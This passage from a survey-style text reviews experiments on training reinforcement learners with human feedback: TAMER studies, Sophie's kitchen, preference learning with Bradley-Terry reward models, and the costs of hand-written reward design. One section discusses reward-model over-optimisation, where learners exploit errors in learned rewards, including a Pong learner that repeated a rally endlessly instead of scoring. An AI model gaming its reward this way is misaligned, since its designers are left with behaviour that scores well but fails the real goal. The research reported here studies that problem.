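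A "brain scanner" above the tiles showed the dog's Q-values as arrows, with longer arrows for stronger preferences. It also showed the move the dog planned to make on each tile. About half the trainers could drag the slider and see the arrows change to preview the effect of that amount of praise or blame. The other trainers saw the arrows change only after they gave feedback.

Each trainer taught one of six types of dog. Four types ran Q-learning with a step size of 0.9 and differed only in their discount rate. The other two were versions of the action-signalling learner, which treats feedback as a label and ignores what comes next. One adds up all the feedback a move has received, and the other averages it.

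| Type of dog | Success with preview | Success without | Steps with preview | Steps without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount rate 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learning, discount rate 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learning, discount rate 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learning, discount rate 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action-signalling, adds feedback | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
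| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

People succeeded in teaching the most short-sighted dog about half the time and the most far-sighted one less than a quarter of the time, although a perfect teacher would find all six dogs equally easy to teach. On average, successful lessons took about twice as many steps as the perfect teacher's.

The preview made no detectable difference to the success rate. It shortened successful lessons by about two steps on average, a barely statistically significant reduction. Both groups could see the dog's Q-values throughout, so the experiment tests the benefit of adding a preview, not the benefit of knowing the learner's state. Even the trainers without a preview knew far more about their learner than the Tetris trainers, who saw only where the pieces landed. Since the preview showed the exact result of one piece of feedback,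 its small effect suggests that people had more trouble planning the whole detour than predicting a single step.

Some of the gap between people and the perfect teacher comes from how Chuang and colleagues counted. They excluded 42 people, mostly for technical problems or for giving hardly any feedback. They also excluded 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, because they thought those trainers had probably been lucky or had misunderstood the goal. But 11 steps is the perfect teacher's average, which includes lessons that were short by luck. Counting the 203 dogs as successes raises the overall success rate from about 35 to about 41 per cent and shortens the average successful lesson from about 22 steps to under 20.

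### Why the short-sighted dog is easier

Chuang and colleagues suggest that people teach best when they can predict the learner and steer it with immediate rewards. A far-sighted dog can come to value a move that the trainer punished. Suppose a trainer gives a dog with a discount rate of 0.9 full praise for going left on tile three, then on tile two, and later on tile three again. The dog now values going left on tile three at 1.72. If the trainer then gives the strongest possible "bad" for stepping left from tile four, the dog's new estimate of that move is -1 + 0.9 × 1.72, or about 0.55. With a discount rate of 0, the estimate would be -1.

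The step size matters as well. Like the most short-sighted Q-learning dog, the averaging dog has a discount rate of 0, so the two differ only in how much weight they give to new feedback. After three full "goods" for going left, one full "bad" takes the Q-learning dog's value for that move from nearly 1 to about -0.8. The averaging dog needs four "bads" before its value falls below 0. People succeeded with the averaging dog about half as often, which suggests that its slowness to discard old feedback made teaching harder in this task. No Q-learning dog had a small step size, so the evidence that a large one helps comes from comparisons with the action-signalling dogs.

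Rapid overwriting suits the four tiles because the trainer has to take back earlier feedback, but it can be a disadvantage elsewhere. The TAMER robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained forgot earlier lessons while its trainer worked on later ones.

Ho and colleagues' participants taught action-signalling learners far more reliably than reward-maximising ones. This conflicts with Chuang and colleagues' results, probably because the tasks differ. On Ho and colleagues' garden path, a trainer could label every step honestly because a correct step stayed correct throughout. On the four tiles, the trainer first has to encourage the dog to walk the wrong way, and an action-signalling learner records that encouragement as evidence that left is correct. Chuang and colleagues also point out that Ho and colleagues had tried few discount rates. Both experiments found far-sighted learners hard to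 teach, but their results differ for short-sighted Q-learners, which did best in Chuang and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether the trainers adapted

A person could have applied one fixed scoring rule throughout, such as 1 for every step left and -1 for every step right. To check this, Chuang and colleagues built 1,000 simulated learners for each person. Each time a simulated learner made a move on a tile, it received feedback the person had given for that move on that tile, but in shuffled order. Shuffling would make no difference under a fixed rule. None of the simulated learners learned to go right from every tile.

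The order of the feedback therefore mattered, and people must have judged the same move differently at different points in the lesson. This supports the premise that trainers correct as they go, and it shows why a reward function that gave each move a fixed score would have been a poor substitute for them. The result is weaker evidence that the trainers were responding to the dog, because a trainer who decided in advance to lure the dog left for ten steps and then turn it round would also fail the shuffle test.

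### Sophie's kitchen

Trainers have to work out what kind of learner they have from its behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) watched 18 people do this while training Sophie, a simulated robot that had to learn to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down or use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Her world had about 10,000 states, and she learned by ordinary Q-learning with a discount rate of 0.75. A mistake such as putting the eggs in the oven ended the attempt and sent her back to the start.

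The trainers sent positive or negative messages with the mouse for as long as they liked, and earned between five and ten dollars depending on how far Sophie then got by herself. All but one succeeded, a much higher rate than on the four tiles, although Sophie's task is vastly larger. But Sophie started at the beginning of her task, so nobody had to plan a detour, and there was no 40-step limit. The trainers also weren't all novices. Their experience with machine learning averaged 3.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, with a wide spread.

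Trainers often used the reward to tell Sophie what to do next. The instructions said that messages were feedback, and that clicking on an object made the message about that object. But 15 of the 18 trainers praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf in front of her, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The algorithm treated every message as a score for what had just happened, so praise meant as "take the bowl" could reinforce whatever Sophie had done before it.

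About 70 per cent of the messages were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly making mistakes. Several said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues offer another explanation. A Q-learner doesn't visibly react to blame, so people may have concluded that Sophie was ignoring it.

Over time the trainers formed a rough picture of the learner. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. A Q-learner looks this way from outside because it explores almost at random and its progress shows only when it starts again after a failure. Many trainers also stopped clicking on individual objects after finding that this "did not seem to be working". They were right, since the algorithm ignored which object a message was about, which could have been explained in the instructions.

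People correctly worked out how Sophie behaved, but this didn't always lead them to teach her better. As they saw that their messages had an effect, they sent more per action, and the rate rose through the first three quarters of the session. A Q-learner gains more from early rewards than from late ones, which means the extra feedback came when it was less useful. The evidence for what people believed comes from interviews, and only 13 people finished without being interrupted by a software fault.

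The researchers then changed Sophie to suit her trainers. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second paper with the same main title, gave people a separate way to send guidance and reported significant improvements in her learning on several measures. In Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), the trainer sends guidance by right-clicking on an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. Another change made Sophie undo her last action after negative feedback, so that blame had a visible effect. Both changes altered the learner and left the trainer knowing no more about the algorithm than before.

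### Showing the trainer what the learner is doing

A designer can also let the trainer see more of the algorithm without changing it. In one version of the kitchen, Sophie looked at the objects she might use before she chose an action. Thomaz found that people training this version gave less guidance when she had few actions to choose from, and more when she had many, than people whose Sophie didn't do this.

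It is less clear whether Sophie learned any faster as a result. Thomaz's thesis concludes that making a learner's state visible changes how people teach, and that this helps the learner. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) describes the gaze result more cautiously, saying that gaze reduced redundant guidance but did not further improve learning. Saving the trainer's effort is still useful, because trainers tire. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) notes that in several earlier TAMER studies people gave plenty of feedback at first and very little later.

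In the 2015 study, Li and colleagues tested two displays with people training a TAMER learner to play Tetris. They recruited 70 people from more than ten countries, at least eight of whom couldn't program, and analysed the 51 who trained a single learner as instructed. Participants trained the learner over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days. One group saw a bar chart of the lines the learner had cleared in each game, another saw a bar chart of its uncertainty about each placement, and a control group saw neither.

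The uncertainty bar measured how unfamiliar the current board was. The program described each board by 46 features, found the three most similar boards on which the learner had already received feedback, and took a weighted average of their distances from the current one. The bar was meant to help trainers notice the unfamiliar boards and judge those.

| What the trainer saw | Trainers | Extra feedback compared with control | Final lines per game |
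|---|---|---|---|
| Neither display | 16 | | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

People trained longer when they saw either a display of the learner's uncertainty or a chart of the lines it had cleared. The group that saw the uncertainty gave by far the most feedback, but its learners played worst. Li and colleagues sum this up with the saying "you get what you measure". Trainers could lower the uncertainty bar by pressing either feedback key, whether or not their judgement was good, whereas the chart of cleared lines rose only when the learner played better.

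They tested this explanation by adding random key presses to the control group's records at moments when the trainer had been silent. When they filled a quarter of the silences, the resulting learners scored about as badly as the uncertainty group's. The explanation is plausible, but the difference it explains may not be real. Neither display's final score differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 and 0.24), so the paper's claim that showing the score improves performance goes further than its data. The increase in feedback is much better supported.

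Even the control learners averaged more lines per game than the best single game in Knox and Stone's 2009 experiment. The control learners had about twice as many features and far more training time, which supports the view that the trainers' judgement wasn't what limited earlier learning from approval alone.

Other displays have done better. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment in which people taught a robot where to place the legs of a chair. When a screen showed what the robot was learning, people's teaching matched the part of the task it was attempting more often than when they had to infer this from its movements, and the robot made smaller errors. Like Sophie's gaze, the screen gave people information they could act on at once, whereas the uncertainty bar showed only that the learner needed some sort of feedback, which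 any key press would provide.

*Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) tests a method that lets the trainer explain more to the learner. Along with a "bad", the trainer can add that another action would have been better, or that the same action would have been right in a different situation. In Tetris, for example, naming a better landing place would give the learner far more information than "bad" alone. TAMER learned faster with such explanations on three simulated tasks, mainly in the early stages. But the trainer was a program that had already mastered each task, so the result does not show how well people would give these explanations.

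### What trainers believe about their effect

A trainer who watches and corrects a learner needs to notice whether the corrections are working, and people can be bad at this. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three controlled experiments on people who gave feedback to an intelligent system. When answers were objectively right or wrong, giving feedback lowered people's trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the feedback had made it more accurate. This may be because looking for errors to correct makes them more noticeable. The effect didn't appear when the feedback was a matter of opinion. A trainer's impression of progress is a poor guide to when to stop, which is a good reason to show trainers a measured score.

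People may also stop giving useful feedback if they can't tell what it does, as Sophie's trainers did with the object messages. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a set of guidelines for designers, warns that such users may withhold feedback or give meaningless answers.

One remedy is for the learner to track what the trainer believes about it. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a learner that estimates what its teacher believes it has learned and sends a message about how this differs from what it has actually learned. In simulated lessons on a sorting rule, it differed little from an ordinary learner when the teacher was optimal. With a less rational simulated teacher, lessons took longer, and the learner adapted its messages to what the teacher most probably meant. This suggests that such messages matter most when teachers are imperfect, though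 the simulations don't show whether people would use them well.

### Explaining the algorithm or coaching the trainer

In these experiments, the learner's design made the largest measured difference to success. Changing the discount rate from 0.9 to 0 doubled the success rate on the four tiles, while the preview barely changed it. Seeing the learner's behaviour helped when it showed people what the learner was about to do. This fits the results from Mountain Car, where trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

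None of these studies compared trainers who were told the learning rule with trainers who were not, while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence that telling them matters little is indirect. It also comes mostly from small simulated tasks. The four-tile task shows that half the trainers can fail at even a tiny task if they have to plan several moves ahead. Explaining the algorithm might help most there, for instance by warning trainers that praise on one tile carries over to the next.

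People can also learn to teach better without learning how the algorithm works. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, ran two experiments in which 30 and 36 people taught a robot by showing it what to do. Without guidance, people found it hard to give effective demonstrations. Feedback on their teaching improved its efficiency by about 169 to 180 per cent. Demonstrating a task makes different demands on a teacher from judging behaviour "good" or "bad", so the gain may be a different size when people teach by judging.

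Knox and Stone coached their Mountain Car trainers to be consistent and to respond quickly. These two rules were based on knowledge of the algorithm, but anyone could follow them without that knowledge.

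## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

A trainer who judges a learner move by move must be present for all of the training, which is manageable for fifteen minutes of *Bowling* but not for weeks of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained learners on Atari games for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. People judged less than 1 per cent of it, and a reward model fitted to their judgements supplied the reward throughout. Earlier researchers had fitted rewards to preferences in small tasks, mostly with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with neural networks on much larger tasks.

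### From choices to rewards

The learner tries to maximise the reward that a reward model computes for each step. From time to time, the program shows a person two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or says that they can't tell. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far, and the learner continues with the new version.

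Since the person never gives a number, the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired comparisons. If $\hat R(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

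The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' points to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model for the five squares has only two numbers, 0.5 for any right move and -0.5 for any left move. In clip A the learner goes right twice from square three, and in clip B it goes left and then right. The rewards add up to 1 for A and 0 for B, so the model predicts that the person will choose A with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73. If the person does choose A, the prediction was 0.27 below 1. With a step size of 1, the program adds 0.27 to the reward of each step in A and subtracts 0.27 from the reward of each step in B. Right occurs twice in A and once in B, so its reward rises to 0.77, while the reward for left falls to -0.77. The model now gives A a probability of 0.82. If the person had chosen B, both rewards would have moved by 0.73 in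 the opposite direction, because the model had given B a probability of only 0.27.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that people answer at random one time in ten. Without this assumption, a single wrong answer on an obvious pair would badly distort the rewards.

If a reward model trained on comparisons of equal-length clips added 1 to every reward, it would predict the same choices, but the learner might behave differently. On the five squares with a discount rate of 0.9, rewards of 0.5 and -0.5 teach the learner to walk out of the door. Rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 teach it to pace by the door for ever, which is worth 9.7 from square five, compared with 1.5 for leaving. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero. They also removed the endings from their tasks, so that a fallen robot, for instance, had to carry on, because an ending can reveal what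 the task is. Removing the endings also solves the problem of the added constant, since every policy then collects it equally often.

### Labels saved, steps not saved

A TAMER learner only has to take the action with the highest predicted approval, whereas a learner trained on a reward model has to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over time, as it would with any other reward. The Atari learners had a discount rate of 0.99, so they still had to explore and assign credit to earlier actions.

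Christiano and colleagues told raters to pick the clip in which better things happen, to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the learner had got into its situation. The raters therefore mostly didn't have to predict the later effects of the learner's actions, so the learner still had to work these out. TAMER learns quickly because its trainers predict these effects when they give feedback.

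The method therefore saves labels. In an Atari game the raters made 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips, which cover at most 275,000 of the learner's 50 million steps, or about half a per cent. The learner still took all 50 million steps, several thousand times as many as the TAMER learners took in *Bowling*, a game that Christiano and colleagues didn't use.

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds on average to judge each comparison, and no task took them more than five hours.

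### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested this on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the learner and used only to score the result. They compared learners taught by people with learners taught by a simulated rater, which always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and with learners trained on the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learners did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. Raters for Ant were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this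 helped more than the similar bonus in the official reward. The true rewards in these tasks are simple formulas of distances, positions and speeds, so other tasks may need more than 700 comparisons. Each human result comes from a single run, and on two of the tasks one of the researchers did the rating.

The seven Atari games were harder. On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, learners trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. On *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* they improved a lot but never caught up. Learners trained on human comparisons usually did as well as those trained on the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40 per cent fewer simulated ones. On *Q\*bert* the human-trained learner never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. On the driving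 game *Enduro* it beat the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Random exploration rarely gets a car past another one, but the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which, as with Ant, saved the learner some trial and error.

The method is most useful where no reward function exists. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* to stay level with traffic with about 1,300. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the backflip shows what well-informed raters can teach.

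People found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On the robot tasks, a model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the clips' true scores, because the scores vary so much in size. On Atari, where the program kept only the sign of each reward, neither method was consistently better.

### Getting more out of each answer

A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, consider this a weakness because people have to make many comparisons. Picking one of the 32 policies on the five squares takes five bits, so it requires at least five comparisons.

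Most answers give less than one bit of information. If the reward model already predicts an answer with 99 per cent confidence, the answer gives 0.08 bits on average. If people answer at random one time in ten, one answer in twenty is wrong, and even the best question gives no more than 0.71 bits. A program can therefore save labour by asking about pairs whose outcome it can't predict. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than asking about random pairs, possibly because the predictions also differ on odd behaviour that the learner will never show again. QPA, a later method that Kharyal and colleagues describe, draws its clips from the learner's recent behaviour. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023)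 measures efficiency by the number of questions as well as by the learner's experience and the computing time, and reports earlier evidence that choosing the questions reduces the number needed.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) first trains the learner without a person, rewarding it for reaching as many different states as possible. An untrained robot only twitches, so clips of it are all about equally bad, and a person's choices between them give little information. After this first stage, the clips show a range of behaviour worth comparing.

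PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from recent steps and then discard them, partly because those algorithms cope well with a changing reward. PEBBLE stores every step and recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the learner can keep training on old steps with up-to-date rewards. This reduces both the environment steps and the comparisons the learner needs.

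### Whether comparisons need more experience than rewards

Anyone who knows the rewards of two clips can work out which is better, but the choice alone doesn't reveal the rewards. Learning from preferences therefore looks harder than learning from reward. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that it needs no more experience in the environment if certain assumptions hold. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

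Their proof places an interface between the person and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in the reward. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a run, the interface checks whether the listed functions give it roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking the person. Otherwise, it asks the person to compare the run many times with one fixed reference run and uses the share of wins to estimate the difference in reward between the two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73 wins out of 100 mean that the run is worth about 1 more than the reference, because $\ln(0.73/0.27)$ is 0.99. The interface then removes the reward functions that fit this estimate badly.

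The learner needs as many episodes as it would with the true reward, and the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and a tolerated loss of $\epsilon$ per episode, one version of the method needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons}$$

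Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into the probability of choosing one option over the other. The first formula has the same form as the earlier one for learning alone, and again comes to 320,000 in the example with 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 1. The Bradley-Terry curve is never steeper than 1/4, so the second formula gives more than 10 million comparisons. The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and real tasks may be much easier than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a person could make enough comparisons.

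*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates exploration from human feedback more completely. Its algorithm explores without any reward and collects comparisons afterwards, so the number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward function is and not on how the environment works.

Wang and colleagues assume that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the curve linking rewards to choices is known, and that its slope is never zero. The last assumption requires people to make mistakes. Suppose one policy always earns 5, and another earns either 0 or some number $x$ with equal probability. A person who always picks the better run will prefer $x$ to 5 and 5 to 0, whether $x$ is 8 or 12. But the second policy earns 4 on average if $x$ is 8 and 6 if it is 12, so no number of perfect answers can show which policy is better. If people choose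 wrongly more often when two runs are close, their error rate shows how far apart the runs are. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when answers contain no errors or when the curve is unknown.

The theory therefore depends on people making mistakes in one particular way. *B-Pref* (2021) warns that the Bradley-Terry model assumes a rater who errs at random, and that systematic bias can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function fits such choices. For these cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. They show that existing methods for two-player games can find such a policy.

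### Ratings instead of comparisons

A rater who sorts clips into several classes can give more information than one who picks the better of two. With eight equally common classes, a rating carries up to three bits, and the rater watches only one clip. Ratings can also show that two clips are both bad, which a comparison can't.

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions and penalises the squared difference between rank and class. Suppose a person has rated three clips 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts total rewards of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5. The model's ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The penalty drops to 0 when the model puts the first two clips in the right order. An earlier rating method also needed a fixed boundary between classes and pushed all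 the clips in a class towards the same predicted total.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks with a program as the rater. On three of the tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than four other methods, three of which used comparisons. It reached a higher final score than they did on four tasks. Each method had the same budget of ratings or comparisons, so the rater judged twice as many clips for the comparison methods. But the simulated rater knew the true score of every clip, which makes absolute ratings much easier to give than they are for people.

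Eight people then rated clips of one or both of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target and a one-legged hopper. They could choose their own scale, and used between 4 and 12 classes. They put only one clip in some classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same environment return. Kharyal and colleagues see these differences as a sign that people notice things the environment reward leaves out. The differences could equally come from inconsistent rating, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it scored the learners by the environment reward.

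Despite this, reward models fitted to 100 ratings per person worked almost as well as models fitted to simulated ratings. On the hopper, R4 reached an average return of 1,410, against 724 for the earlier rating method. The participants made no comparisons, so the study doesn't show that people's ratings work better than their comparisons would. Seven of the eight also had a background in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than their authors.

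### Mixing kinds of feedback on one budget

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits a single reward model to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stop signals together. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how likely it is under a given reward function. The formula for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, and in the one for stop signals, the supervisor becomes more likely to step in as the learner's recent mistakes add up. Because every formula refers to the same reward function, nobody has to choose how much weight to give a rating relative to a demonstration.

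In Baur and colleagues' main experiment, combining the four kinds of feedback worked best or nearly best in four of six simulated tasks. But on the small grids the combination used 385 pieces of feedback, while comparisons alone used 64. They therefore repeated the test with the same total for every method, 64 pieces on the grids and 256 on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In the table, a learner that acts at random scores 0 and one trained on the true reward scores 100.

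| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with a rare reward | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

With equal budgets, the advantage of using all four types of feedback disappeared on the grids. The best pair was demonstrations with ratings on every task except the grid with a trap, where it was comparisons with ratings. Differences of a few points mean little, since many grid scores have a standard error of 10 points or more. The two remaining tasks were so easy that every method scored above 97.

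These scores are also optimistic, because the researchers searched for the best split of each budget by testing the results against the true reward, which a designer who needs human feedback doesn't have. All the feedback was simulated, and a demonstration counted as one piece of feedback, just like a rating, although giving one usually takes a person longer.

Mixing types of feedback did protect against most kinds of bad feedback. On the first two grids, a learner with all four types kept at least 90 per cent of its score when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stop signals, but only 38 to 50 per cent when they corrupted the demonstrations.

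### Optimising the reward model too far

A reward model is accurate only near the behaviour that people have judged. A learner that tries hard enough to maximise the model's predicted reward will find behaviour for which the model predicts too high a reward. From then on, the predicted reward rises while the true reward falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

Measuring it precisely would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model whose scores counted as the truth. It chose between pairs of answers that a language model had written, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to its choices and optimised against those. They measured the learner's change in behaviour by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, which is 0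 at the start and grows as the learner's choices move away from its original ones. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{or}\qquad R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for a method in which the program writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down.

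If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 in the first formula, the true reward peaks at a gain of 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The gain falls to zero at $d = 4$. With reinforcement learning, the gain declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, though the first fits them about equally well.

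More comparisons delay the fall. With fewer than about 2,000, Gao and colleagues' reward models of all sizes did hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a learner can safely go with a given number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ is never more than

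$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. The logarithm grows very slowly, so ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Doubling the possible gain takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for example a trillion instead of a thousand. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model as the judge, this kind of formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

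The theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. If a person instead answers questions while the learner trains, each new question can be about behaviour the learner has just discovered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward models captured only part of the true reward, and some learners behaved bizarrely. In *Pong*, a learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A person who saw clips of that rally during training could rate it lower, much as a trainer who watches and corrects the learner can.

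Labels collected before training can be enough if the labelled clips include good behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues had eight raters judge a fixed set of clips, and the resulting learners did well. But the clips came from a robot that had practised with the true reward, so they included successful runs, which wouldn't be available for a new task. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before training and spread the rest over the run, roughly halving the rate of comparisons each time the number of steps doubled.

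## The cost of writing a reward function and the cost of human feedback

A fair comparison of human feedback and environment reward has to count the work people do for each, as well as trials and labels. A hand-written reward function may be only a few lines of code, but an engineer usually has to write it several times and train a learner after each attempt to see what it does. Human feedback takes seconds of a person's attention per judgement.

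### Trial and error for the designer

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 per cent said by trial and error. The engineer writes a function, trains a learner on it, watches the result, changes the function and repeats the process. Each attempt requires at least one training run. Even on the small grid that Booth and colleagues used, a run with a neural-network learner took 3 to 11 minutes, and they repeated each run ten times because results vary by chance.

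In the Hungry Thirsty task, a learner moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps at which the learner isn't hungry. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The obvious choice is 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise. Engineers often shape this reward, for example by adding points for not being thirsty.

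Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning and ranked them by the learner's score. When they changed only the learner's discount rate or step size and ranked the functions again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function kept the learner fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount rate of 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99.

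Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because at a discount rate of 0.5, the lowest tested, food nine steps away keeps only 0.2 per cent of its value, so a reward function has to reward something closer to work. But the rankings also disagreed when only the step size changed. Comparing four learning algorithms on 107 functions that people had written gave similar results, with agreement between -0.08 and 0.25. An engineer who tunes a reward function by watching one learner therefore fits it to that learner, and may have to start again after changing the algorithm.

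### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to solve Hungry Thirsty. All had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. Each person chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three learners. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. All but one added intermediate rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

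The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted function directly, so any failure came from the function, not the learner. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 functions described the task correctly. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 people (53 per cent) wrote functions whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts.

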